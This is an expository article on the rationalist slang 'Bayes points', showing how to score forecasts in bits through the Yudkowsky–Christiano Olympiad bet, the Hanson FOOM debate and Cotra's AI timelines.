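# Bayes points: informal credit for correct predictions among rationalists and AI forecasters

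## What does "Bayes points" mean?

"Bayes points" is slang for the credit a person earns when something happens that they had thought more likely than other people did. The phrase is used on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and among the overlapping group of people who make forecasts about AI. In a typical example from a 2021 argument there, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and has warned about AI for decades, wanted Paul Christiano to write down what he expected of the next five years. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yudkowsky hoped to disagree with some of the predictions, but even if he didn't, Christiano could still "collect Bayes points for the Next Five Years". Nobody keeps a tally of these points or awards them, and their only use is to give other people a reason to listen.

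Rationalists and AI forecasters state forecasts as probabilities, such as "there is a 30% chance that this happens by 2030", and they mean the numbers literally. In his 2005 essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky holds that a person should say "98%" only if they could answer a hundred independent questions of the same difficulty and expect to get about two wrong. He compares probability to a lump of clay that the forecaster has to spread over the possible outcomes. Putting more clay on one outcome leaves less for the others, so a forecaster loses credit when a bold forecast fails. Without that penalty, the credit for being right would mean very little.

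The "Bayes" is Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English mathematician whose theorem tells a reasoner how far to change their mind. In words: take the odds you gave one hypothesis against another before the evidence came in, and multiply them by how much more probable the first hypothesis made that evidence. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two hypotheses about the weather look equally good to you, and the first implies a 60% chance of rain tomorrow while the second implies 30%. It rains. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so your odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and your confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to about 67%. (Had you started at 1:100 against it, the same rain would have taken you only to 2:100. The ratio measures the push that the evidence gives, and leaves out where you were standing.)

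A bit is one doubling of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits, 8 is three bits, and 1/2 is minus one bit. Bits are convenient because you can add them across successive pieces of evidence instead of multiplying the ratios.

Bayes points apply the same comparison to people instead of hypotheses. The clearest statement of this is a reply in a LessWrong thread in which a user called Quinn wanted a quick link to send to anyone who didn't know the phrase. In the reply's example, Alice gave the evidence twice the probability that Bob gave it, so she gets one Bayes point. In the weather example, if Alice said 60% and Bob said 30%, and it rained, Alice is one bit ahead of Bob. If it had stayed dry, she would have been about 0.8 of a bit behind him, because she gave dry weather 40% and he gave it 70%, a ratio of 4/7.

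Forecasters can also earn credit when something doesn't happen. Christiano gave an example in the 2021 argument. Yudkowsky gives a 20% chance to something crazy, Christiano says it's more like 5%, they collect five such questions, and when none of the five things happens, Christiano gets "a bayes point". He is right if the five questions are independent. Each non-event favors him by a ratio of 95/80, or about a quarter of a bit, so all five give him 1.2 bits. If exactly one of the five things happened, Yudkowsky would gain two bits from it and finish about one bit ahead.

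### Rival readings

People in Quinn's thread didn't agree on the meaning. The user who supplied Alice and Bob said they had always taken the phrase literally, as a count of bits. Someone else thought it meant having "called a thing ahead of time" and being more credible in future as a result. On a third reading, which had little to do with prediction, Bayes points were praise for showing a truth-seeking character. For example, someone who came up with a new theory of AI alignment would earn them by then writing a long post about how deeply flawed the theory was. Several of these people weren't sure they understood the term, and one said that if it only meant making good predictions, "credibility" or "predictive accuracy" would do just as well.

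The literal count and the credibility reading are closely related, since credibility is roughly what a listener grants a forecaster after counting the bits. They differ when nobody has stated any numbers. Someone who correctly predicts an event in plain prose can gain credibility because readers will remember it, but no one can calculate a ratio from the prediction afterwards. The truth-seeking reading is less closely related to the other two, because it requires neither an event nor a second forecaster.

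Yudkowsky switched between these meanings in 2021. After talking about Bayes points, he told Christiano that a narrower, more falsifiable forecast about machine translation would gain him "virtue points" if it came true. Christiano replied that he was mostly not after virtue points. He wanted some indication that he should take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if it was right, and some feedback to snap Yudkowsky out of it if it was wrong, which is what the literal kind of point is for.

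An even broader use doesn't require anyone to state a forecast. In a dispute over Yudkowsky's own record, one commenter credited him with "a bajillion" points. The commenter argued that people who keep making good long-term decisions, or who reach an opinion well before everyone else, must be doing some kind of forecasting in their heads, because whether a long-term decision was good depends on what happens later. By this reasoning, one success might be luck, but a long run of them is much harder to put down to chance.

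There's something to this, but it can't be turned into bits, because you can't infer from a sensible decision what probability was behind it. Someone may be right to start a company they think has a 10% chance of working, because the payoff would be enormous. If the company thrives, an onlooker who had privately given it a 20% chance predicted the result better than the founder did, by one bit. The other side in that dispute cited Elon Musk, who has achieved a lot but is notoriously bad at predicting dates.

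The readings give very different results in the case of the self-critical theorist. Suppose she gave her theory an 80% chance of holding up, a skeptical colleague gave it 20%, and it failed. The colleague had put 80% on failure and she had put 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the colleague is ahead by two bits. On the literal reading, her own post shows that she lost Bayes points. On the credibility reading, the colleague also gains, provided the doubts were public beforehand; doubts voiced only after the post shouldn't count for much. On the truth-seeking reading, she gets all the points. On the widest reading, it depends on what she does next, since dropping a failed theory early might turn out to be the best research decision of her career. A reader therefore needs to know which sense the speaker means to judge whether "she got Bayes points for that" is true.

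Even people who agree on the literal sense can disagree about who the other forecaster should be. Yudkowsky thought a person could start earning points without an opponent. In macroeconomics, for example, he believed he could write down things he considered obvious, contradict many popular opinions, and get credit later even if nobody had argued against him. Christiano found this hard to make sense of. He said Yudkowsky's forecasts were bold compared with what markets or elite opinion expected, "but so what?" He knew how to compare one predictor with another, but mostly didn't know what it would mean to evaluate one on an absolute scale. He asked what he should conclude about Yudkowsky if two out of twenty published forecasts came true.

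The mathematics supports Christiano here, because a likelihood ratio compares two probabilities. Yudkowsky's version can work if popular opinion at the time takes Bob's place, but then somebody has to put a number on the probability implied by popular opinion, and that number is usually a guess made afterwards.

The main advice to Quinn was to avoid the phrase with anyone who doesn't already know it and say "points for making a correct prediction" instead. Another reply warned that a link wouldn't help most people who lacked the background to follow an explanation, and that anyone it did help might do better with something more general, such as LessWrong's page on probability theory.

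### Scoring a hypothesis and scoring a person

The user who explained Alice and Bob called the step from hypotheses to people an analogy. If Alice and Bob each held one fixed hypothesis about how things work, giving Alice a point would literally be applying Bayes' theorem to her hypothesis. But most people hold several hypotheses at once and change the weights over time.

Suppose Carol thinks two theories of AI progress are equally likely. Under the first, the next model has a 90% chance of passing some exam, and under the second, it has a 10% chance, so Carol forecasts 50%. Dan forecasts 25%. The model passes, and Carol gains one bit on Dan. The same result favors the first theory over the second by 9 to 1, or just over three bits, so Carol now considers the first theory 90% likely and would give a similar exam next year an 82% chance. Her next forecast will therefore come from different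 beliefs than the forecast that earned the point. If someone now asks her about a different subject, such as export controls on computer chips, her answer will come from some other hypothesis that the exam didn't test.

It can be unclear which of a forecaster's estimates should count. When Yudkowsky and Christiano were working toward what became a bet on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky noted that hearing Christiano's number had probably moved his own, and said they should compare the estimates each had formed independently. After looking at old Olympiad papers, Christiano doubled his estimate from 4% to 8% and said he deserved to lose some points regardless. The 4% is probably the right number for judging the picture of AI progress he started with, but it's also reasonable to count the 8% when judging him as a forecaster, because it reflects his checking and revising.

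People also award points to whole worldviews. In another LessWrong argument, which touched on accidents in state bioweapons programs, one side claimed that a worldview in which people will do "wild and reckless things" loses fewer Bayes points than the opposing one. A commenter pointed out that "wild and reckless" describes how people think and act, but doesn't specify the results. Two people could share that worldview and still assign quite different probabilities to a disaster. Nobody can score the worldview until someone who holds it gives a probability for a particular outcome.

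It is possible to score a person's predictions properly. In Yudkowsky's example game in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, players bet on whether a light will flash red, green or blue, and they can revise their bets as often as they like until the experimenter presses the button. The score covers every flash and is based on the probabilities the player stated, regardless of what the player privately thought. People who award Bayes points in conversation rarely have such a series of stated probabilities to score.

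### Where the phrase comes from

That essay is the most visible precursor of the idea. Yudkowsky first considers paying players in proportion to the play money they put on the winning color, and shows that this fails. If red comes up half the time, blue 30% and green 20%, a player does best by putting everything on red, so the experimenter learns almost nothing about what the player believes. He wants a rule under which honest probabilities earn the highest expected score, and two flashes earn the same total whether the experimenter scores them one at a time or as a pair. Only the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome meets both requirements. A player who gave the winning color 25% scores minus two bits, and one who gave it 3% scores about minus five.

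These scores can never rise above zero, but people can still talk about gaining Bayes points if they count the difference between two forecasters' scores. When it rains, Alice's 60% forecast scores −0.74 bits and Bob's 30% scores −1.74, so Alice gains one point over Bob.

Some rationalists have played for points almost exactly like these. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, ran a prediction game at its 2012 events in which each player updated the previous player's bet and was scored on how far they moved it toward the truth. Doubling the probability of the right answer earned 100 points. A player who raised an opening bet from 50% to 99% gained 98.55 points if the event happened and lost 564.39 if it didn't, so people learned about overconfidence quickly. Players called the units "bits".

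They also noticed loopholes. Two players could agree that one would make stupid bets for the other to correct, then split the prize, which was a book in one participant's case. They could also take turns overriding each other forever, each expecting to profit every time. The organizers relied on human judgment to prevent this and, according to the person who ran the markets, threatened to glare fearsomely at cheats.

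The first use of the phrase has not been established. The slang may have grown out of the essay and games like these, but that is a guess based on how closely its literal meaning matches both. By 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were both using the phrase without explaining it, so it was in circulation by then and could well be much older. It is unrelated to the "Bayes point machine", a machine-learning method for sorting data into classes.

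## How many points is a correct prediction worth?

Say that one forecaster gives an event probability p and another gives it q. If the event happens, the first forecaster's credit over the second, in bits, is

log₂(p / q)

and if it doesn't happen, the credit is

log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

These formulas are the comparison between Alice and Bob written in symbols.

The two possible gains are often unequal. If one person says 16% and the other says 8%, the first gains exactly one bit if the event happens, because 16 is twice 8. If it doesn't happen, the second gains log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. That seems fair, since both thought the event was unlikely and the second was only slightly more confident that it wouldn't happen.

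Bits add over independent events because the likelihood ratios multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Adding also works for dependent events if both people restate their probabilities for the second event after seeing the first, but it fails if they fix all their probabilities at the start. Suppose the forecasters had said 16% and 8% for Google winning some prize, and the same for OpenAI, and both companies won because of one shared advance in method. Simple addition gives two bits, but the second win was nearly certain given the first and should add almost nothing.

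The logarithmic score from Yudkowsky's game with the colored light is usually called the log score, and a rule like it, under which honesty has the best expected score, is called a proper scoring rule. To see why honesty pays, suppose you believe b and say r. Your expected score is

b·log₂(r) + (1 − b)·log₂(1 − r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives b/r = (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is true only when r equals b. Someone who believes 16% and says so expects a score of −0.634 bits. If they say 8% instead, they expect −0.684 bits, which is 0.05 bits lower than the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports 16%.

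### The Olympiad bet

In at least one dispute about AI, the forecasters set the credit before anyone knew the answer. The dispute was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which pre-university students get six very hard problems over two days and about 8% of them win gold medals. In November 2021, during a longer argument about how abruptly AI would advance, Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for any near-term question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI systems solved a series of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and then won Olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. After more thought he raised it to 2%, and he gave less than 4% to gold by the end of 2025.

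Someone pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 8%. Yudkowsky said his own was at least 16%. Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 Olympiad, then went through ten years of old papers and imagined a very impressive automated theorem prover taking each one. Two of the years looked possible, four looked tough but possible, and four looked unlikely. He had also underestimated how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. After this review, he raised his estimate to 8%. He kept his estimate at 4% for a harder feat, solving the hardest problem on the paper.

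OpenAI's theorem-proving result in early 2022 prompted Christiano (2022) to write down the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest, work within the contest's time limits, and reach a gold-medal score in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky would get no credit for a silver or bronze unless he made separate predictions about those. He never gave a number for the hardest problem, so there was no credit to win or lose on it.

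If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit (a factor of two) of "epistemic credit", meaning how much more weight a person's views deserve after a result. If none did, Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than one bit after a win. He asked Yudkowsky to state a higher probability beforehand if so, because Christiano would then get correspondingly more credit if no AI won. At 30%, for instance, Yudkowsky could have gained 1.9 bits but would have risked 0.4. Yudkowsky didn't revise his number, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

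Christiano also wrote down how an AI gold would change his views on AI. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. In odds, the first is a move from 1:3 to 2:3, which is one bit, and the second is about 1.2 bits. So he expected a gold medal to change his views on AI roughly as much as his view of Yudkowsky. If the AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he expected to change his views on AI somewhat less.

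### The result

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computation took two to three days. At the time, one LessWrong commenter noted that traders put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 69% and estimated that Yudkowsky could expect to win over half a bit. The formulas give an expected gain of 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.65 bits.

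A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company's language model had solved five of the six problems. The model read the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English, and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs and awarded 35 points out of 42. OpenAI didn't take part in the official grading and had three former medalists mark its model's proofs. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, both models solved the same five problems and scored 35, the threshold for gold.

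A reader of Christiano's post had set up a market on the bet at Manifold, a website where people trade play money on future events. The market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter under the post later reported that it had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

Mowshowitz thought the outcome wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 no AI did. That describes Christiano's view fairly, but the bet for which both he and Yudkowsky gave probabilities was about whether an AI would win gold, and Yudkowsky won it.

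The deadline complicates the arithmetic more. Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the 2025 contest. Before the result, Christiano commented on Manifold that he would probably have gone up to 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December. If Yudkowsky's 16% was for that easier version, the fair comparison is 16 to 10, and the win is worth 0.68 of a bit. If you instead use the 4% Christiano gave before looking at any papers, it's worth two bits.

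Yudkowsky's one-bit gain was also only relative to Christiano. Another commenter on Christiano's post gave a 30% chance of gold, based only on an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought, and finished 0.9 of a bit ahead of Yudkowsky and 1.9 ahead of Christiano. A third commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy about the bet, and he said he would have loved Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian view.

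### How much could one bet show?

You can work out before a bet how much credit it will produce on average. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.131, so he could expect to gain

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.05 bits.

If 8% was right, Christiano could expect to gain

0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits.

Both are tiny. Suppose you want five bits before you take one forecaster's side, which is odds of 32 to 1, or about 97% confidence if you began undecided. At 0.05 bits per bet you would need about 100 independent bets like this one, and at 0.04 about 120. These figures are based on averages. If 16% was right for all 100 bets, the 8% forecaster would still have about an 11% chance of finishing ahead, which happens whenever 11 or fewer of the events occur.

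The Olympiad bet happened to produce twenty times the credit that even a believer in the 16% could have expected. Had no AI won gold, which both men thought much more likely, the bet would have shifted only about an eighth of a bit of credit after nearly four years. Christiano knew that these updates are "slow going" and wished the two had a bigger portfolio of bets.

Larger disagreements would have required far fewer bets. In the 2021 discussion, somebody suggested finding an event that Yudkowsky thought well over 50% likely and Christiano thought under 50%. If one person says 75% and the other says 25%, whoever is right can expect to gain about 0.8 bits per bet, so six or seven bets would be enough for five bits. Yudkowsky replied that such events would be very hard to find. He said he was rarely above 75% on anything that wasn't obvious, because the future isn't that easy to predict. I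 think this is the main practical limit on the method, because two careful people who disagree a lot about where AI is going may still give fairly similar probabilities to most things that could happen in the next few years.

### Weights and wagers

One way to use a bit of credit is to treat the two forecasters as a mixture of experts. You give each a weight, and your forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each event, you multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. With equal weights on Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%, you start at 12%. If an AI wins gold, the weights go from 1:1 to 16:8, so Yudkowsky counts for twice as much as Christiano. If no AI wins, they go to 84:92, so Christiano counts for 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano originally explained the stakes using these factors of 2 and 1.1.

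He added that the numbers are the same if both men bet their credit on a prediction market using the Kelly rule, which John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. The rule gives the share of your money to bet to maximize the expected logarithm of your wealth. A gambler who follows it never bets everything on an uncertain event, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano each start with 1,000 credits and trade a contract that pays one credit if an AI wins gold. At a price of 0.12, under the Kelly rule, Yudkowsky spends about 45 credits on the contract and Christiano spends 333 betting against it, so both trade the same number of contracts. If an AI wins, Yudkowsky has 1,333 credits and Christiano has 667, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI wins, Yudkowsky has 955 and Christiano has 1,045, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. A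 commenter on the post did nearly the same calculation at odds of 9 to 1, with Yudkowsky putting up 37 credits, and got corresponding ratios of 2 to 1 and 1.08 to 1.

Kelly betting matches the mixture of experts because each bet multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by their own probability for the outcome divided by the market's. When an AI wins, the bet multiplies Yudkowsky's wealth by 0.16/0.12 and Christiano's by 0.08/0.12. The market's probability cancels when you compare them, so Yudkowsky's wealth grows by a factor of 16/8 relative to Christiano's.

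This settles a later dispute over how many bits Yudkowsky earned from the Olympiad bet. In a LessWrong thread mostly about the researcher Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines, one commenter said he would get only one bit. Another answered that buying at 12% and selling at 84% earns 2.8 bits. That figure is correct for someone who puts all their money into the contract at 12% and sells at 84%, since they end up with seven times as much, and log₂(7) is about 2.8. But that person would have lost everything if no AI had won. Yudkowsky's 16% estimate justified staking less than 5% of his credit at that price. The second commenter soon noticed this and agreed that the bet was probably worth about one bit.

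Yudkowsky would have had to say 84% at the start, against someone who said 12%, to earn 2.8 bits from a correct forecast. He would have lost about 2.5 bits if he had been wrong.

### How far should an observer move?

The strongest challenge to the one-bit figure came from a commenter on Christiano's post, who accepted the bit but not the doubling of Yudkowsky's weight. The commenter would have updated by a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did, particularly since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. A factor of 1.05 is about 0.07 bits, so Yudkowsky would need about fourteen such wins to double his weight.

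The disagreement is about which hypotheses to compare. A factor of two is right if you want to know whose probability to use for this event. But most people want to know whose view of AI to trust, and the two views may imply nearly the same chance of gold at the Olympiad. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 12.6% chance and Christiano's implied 12%, a gold would favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.05. The rest of the gap between 16% and 8% would come from how each man happened to guess about competition mathematics that week.

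Christiano largely conceded the point. He replied that the bet was between a few hours of his thinking and a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and was imperfect evidence about whose model was right. He added that observers had other evidence about both of them that wasn't independent of the bet. He agreed that the 2x and 1.1x figures were unreasonable as a prescription and moved them into a footnote, but he kept the one bit in the main text and still endorsed the method in general.

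In a 2025 comment on Manifold, he said he thought part of his error had little to do with forecasting AI, because he had raised his estimate within a week in 2021 without seeing any progress in AI. He attributed that part to overestimating how hard tasks are in a field he knew, and to Yudkowsky having picked out the claim he disagreed with most. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which counts modestly against his view of AI.

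The 2025 exam was also unusually favorable to AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the problems in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. It found that five of the six problems were easy or medium, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was among the three hardest in the same period, and neither company's model solved it. Epoch AI concluded that the medals mostly showed that AI systems had become more reliable on the kinds of problems they could already solve.

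Christiano thought an AI might win gold in a lucky year by solving the geometry, the inequalities and the two easiest problems, while hard combinatorics stayed out of reach for language models. The problem that neither model solved in 2025 was hard combinatorics. However, he had expected the lucky winner to be a more traditional theorem prover in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, whereas the 2025 winners were language models and needed 35.

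## Who gained points from AI progress since GPT-2?

In the Olympiad bet, both forecasters stated a probability and agreed on a deadline. Most of the points people have claimed from AI progress since 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, rest on older and vaguer statements, and some rest on events that haven't happened yet.

### The 2008 debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. A book collects their posts and a live debate they held in 2011. Yudkowsky expected AI to go "FOOM", meaning that a single project's abilities would jump over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The project could soon build more than everyone else put together. Hanson expected slower growth spread across many firms. He thought software copies of human brains ("ems") would come before AI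 designed from scratch, and that designed AI would need a lot of custom engineering for each skill.

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that his own predictions had come off better than Hanson's "compared to the way that history went". He also named two people who had made bold, correct predictions. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected deep learning to work at all and then expected to use it to beat Go. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, expected that just stacking more layers would keep bringing improvements and lead to models like those two. Both men committed years of work and a lot of computing power to their predictions, but that doesn't show what probabilities they assigned, and Yudkowsky gave none.

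Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky's claim about the debate was an after-the-fact opinion. Commenters on the essay then went through the debate item by item.

Hanson's clearest miss, which Zack Davis brought up, was his prediction that AI able to use CYC, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, "should be feasible well before" AI able to use random human writing. Language models learned from random human writing, and as of 2026 this question is as settled as any in the debate. The number of bits the miss is worth is still a guess, because it depends on what probabilities the two men would have given. If Hanson's "should" meant 85% and Yudkowsky would have said 50%, Yudkowsky gains log₂(50/15), or about 1.7 bits, over Hanson.

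Christiano credited Yudkowsky on two more items. The first was overall optimism about AI, where he thought Hanson looked "unusually bad". Hanson had reached a timeline of about 300 years by asking researchers how far their field had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had said 5%, a rate at which the whole distance would take 400 years. In 2022 Christiano tried ten analogy puzzles of Mitchell's kind on an OpenAI model, and by his count it got nine right. Ems still seemed far off, as even Jotto999 agreed. The second item was whether general methods would beat engineering for each separate domain. Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on this and Hanson typical. Both items look at least as good for Yudkowsky now, since the same general kind of network writes prose, computer code and Olympiad proofs.

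But Christiano also listed claims of similar importance on which Yudkowsky looked bad, chiefly the size of the project. AI development had become a billion-dollar business by 2022, and Christiano thought nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. People were now mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 at GPT-3, and that the right nine of them could probably have gone 80% as fast. Christiano thought the teams behind those models were even smaller, but said neither model was anywhere near taking over the world and modern projects were already larger.

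Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors, including some people in roles such as legal work and product management. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had grown more doubtful of his view over the past year, though he still expected small groups to stay less than twelve months behind the leaders. As of 2026, the leaders are large companies, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. By one measure, the best Chinese models were only about four months behind in mid-2026, but the companies that make them also have far more than ten people. The evidence on this item has shifted further against Yudkowsky since Christiano listed it.

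Another of Habryka's defenses was that an AI could kill nearly everyone with a cheap bioweapon without its owner ever becoming a $300 trillion company. Christiano pointed out that this isn't the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008. It may well be more worrying, but a forecaster can't earn points for one prediction by substituting another.

Christiano's other main complaint was about how quickly AI would go from mediocre to excellent. Yudkowsky had drawn the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny on the full scale of intelligence, and many readers took this to mean that AI would cross the human range almost at once. Christiano said in 2022 that this prediction was doing badly in one domain after another, even in games. After the Olympiad golds of 2025, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history,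 or about five years.

Whether five years is long depends on whose prediction Yudkowsky's is compared with. It hurts his case against Christiano, who expected a gradual crossing, but may not hurt it against Hanson, who expected the crossing to take centuries. It's also hard to say when the crossing started or whether it has ended, because current models know far more than any human but are still worse than an ordinary person at some tasks.

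*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate from the text, mostly counted only predictions that the debaters had affirmed more than once. After rereading the posts, the scorer concluded that people's memories of the debate differ somewhat from what the two men wrote. One reader suspected that the scorer had read Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would have rejected. Another LessWrong commenter, who also scored the debate, gave Yudkowsky a point because companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse very little, and gave Hanson a point on human content because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people.

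The central question of the debate is still open. AI has begun to speed up AI research, but there has been no sudden jump. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had sped up their coding about fourfold, while some outside forecasters thought twofold was more realistic. AI companies also sell these tools to everyone, which Christiano considered much closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But the 2008 argument was mostly about AI more capable than today's, so a sudden jump could still come.

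Yudkowsky has said that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was, because simple systems generalized so well when given more computing power. If so, his view was closer to the truth than Hanson's, but the outcome surprised him too. He also drew a conclusion that doesn't support his 2008 position. If scale alone can take AI to human level and somewhat beyond, without the system improving itself, he concluded that the world might spend a while with AI short of superintelligence.

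### Expecting AGI early

One LessWrong user made the broader claim that Yudkowsky "earns a ton of Bayes points" for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes, long before deep learning took off. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The user admitted to not taking the possibility seriously until about 2018, and thought a calm observer should have given AGI within 50 years more than a 10% chance. In old interviews on the site, about a dozen AI experts had called the question unknowable or said AGI was impossible even in principle. Only Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had agreed with Yudkowsky.

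How many bits are in a ton? Suppose Yudkowsky gave AGI in our lifetimes 80% and a typical expert gave it 10%. (Neither number is on record.) If it arrives, he gains three bits on the expert, and if it doesn't, he loses log₂(20/90), or 2.2. Someone who now considers it 90% likely could credit him with

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 2.5 bits

in expectation. That is a lot more than the Olympiad bet produced, but it depends on how dismissive the experts were. Against an expert who gave 1%, he stands to gain 6.3 bits. Against an expert who called the question unknowable, there is no number to divide by.

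The same LessWrong user thought two other people had done better, because they had forecast dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, saw very early that computing power would matter most. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, had a median of 2028 in 2008, according to a reply. But the user didn't think it had been a mistake to give them little credence at the time, since for every Moravec or Legg there were dozens of forecasters who turned out wrong. Even if events since 2008 had favored Legg's view by four bits, someone who gave it odds of 1 to 50 then would now be at 16 to 50, or only 24%.

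Another reply shows why a forecaster can deserve credit for predicting how AGI will be built but not when. Its writer recalled giving about a 20% chance, in 2016, that scaling up deep learning could produce AGI without major breakthroughs. Their median date for AGI was still later than 2035, because so much more computing power seemed necessary. These beliefs are reasonably compatible, though the original poster thought they conflicted. If scaling turns out to be sufficient, the 20% forecast earns 3.3 bits more than a 2% forecast would, regardless of when AGI arrives.

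People in the thread also disagreed about Yudkowsky's view of neural networks. One commenter credited him with predicting short timelines but said he got almost everything else wrong about how advanced AI would work, and had dismissed neural networks in favor of legible logic. The original poster recalled that Yudkowsky had thought no approach stood out as promising. Even if so, he earns fewer points on this question than Hassabis, who did pick an approach. If Yudkowsky spread his probability evenly over five approaches, including deep learning, and Hassabis put 80% on deep learning, Hassabis is two bits ahead.

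In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel weighed Yudkowsky's early prediction about AI against the rest of his track record. Garfinkel argued that at each stage of his career, Yudkowsky had made some dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology, without obviously learning from the earlier ones. He thought this record at least balanced out the early success on AI, so Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. He acknowledged that his essay did little to show how to weigh the two. Someone who often predicts dramatic things will be early on the one that comes true, so the failed predictions reduce how much credit Yudkowsky should get for foresight. He still deserves some, because most experts missed this one.

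### Cotra's timelines report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, that estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI. Her median was around 2050. In February 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Yudkowsky treated 2050 as Open Philanthropy's doctrine. A friend of Cotra's replied that he was "really overstating" his Bayes points. Cotra had given 15% to AGI before 2036, and perhaps 10% to the years from 2025 to 2036. A group with shorter timelines might have given those years 40%.

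If AGI arrives in that window, the rival gains

log₂(40/10) = 2 bits,

and if it doesn't, the rival gets

log₂(60/90) = −0.58 bits.

The rival should expect to come out ahead if the true chance is above 23%. A gain of two bits is substantial, but the rival has to wait for it, and the friend thought it was still plausible that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2036.

The argument sounded bigger than two bits because people were comparing medians. Another commenter noted that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of affordability by 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100, with no single year getting much more than 2%. The commenter compared this to life expectancy: a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but that didn't mean she would die in that year, and around 5% of such women died by 2005. Similarly, a forecaster with a median of 2040 can sound very different from one with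 a median of 2050. But if the second forecaster gives 25% to arrival by 2040, an arrival before then puts the first only one bit ahead.

Forecasters with short timelines also lose points as years pass without AGI. Suppose the rival's 2020 forecast was 20% for AGI before 2025, 40% for 2025 to 2036 and 40% for later or never, and Cotra's was 5%, 10% and 85%. When 2025 came without AGI, the rival had already lost log₂(95/80), or a quarter of a bit, relative to Cotra. If AGI arrives by 2036, the rival will still be two bits ahead overall. But a forecaster who had put all 60% on the second period would be 2.6 bits ahead, so the rival lost 0.6 bits by putting 20% on the years before 2025. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, the rival's 40% is compared with Cotra's 85%, and the rival finishes 1.1 bits behind. The earlier figure of 0.58 is smaller because it groups the years before 2025 with those after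 2036.

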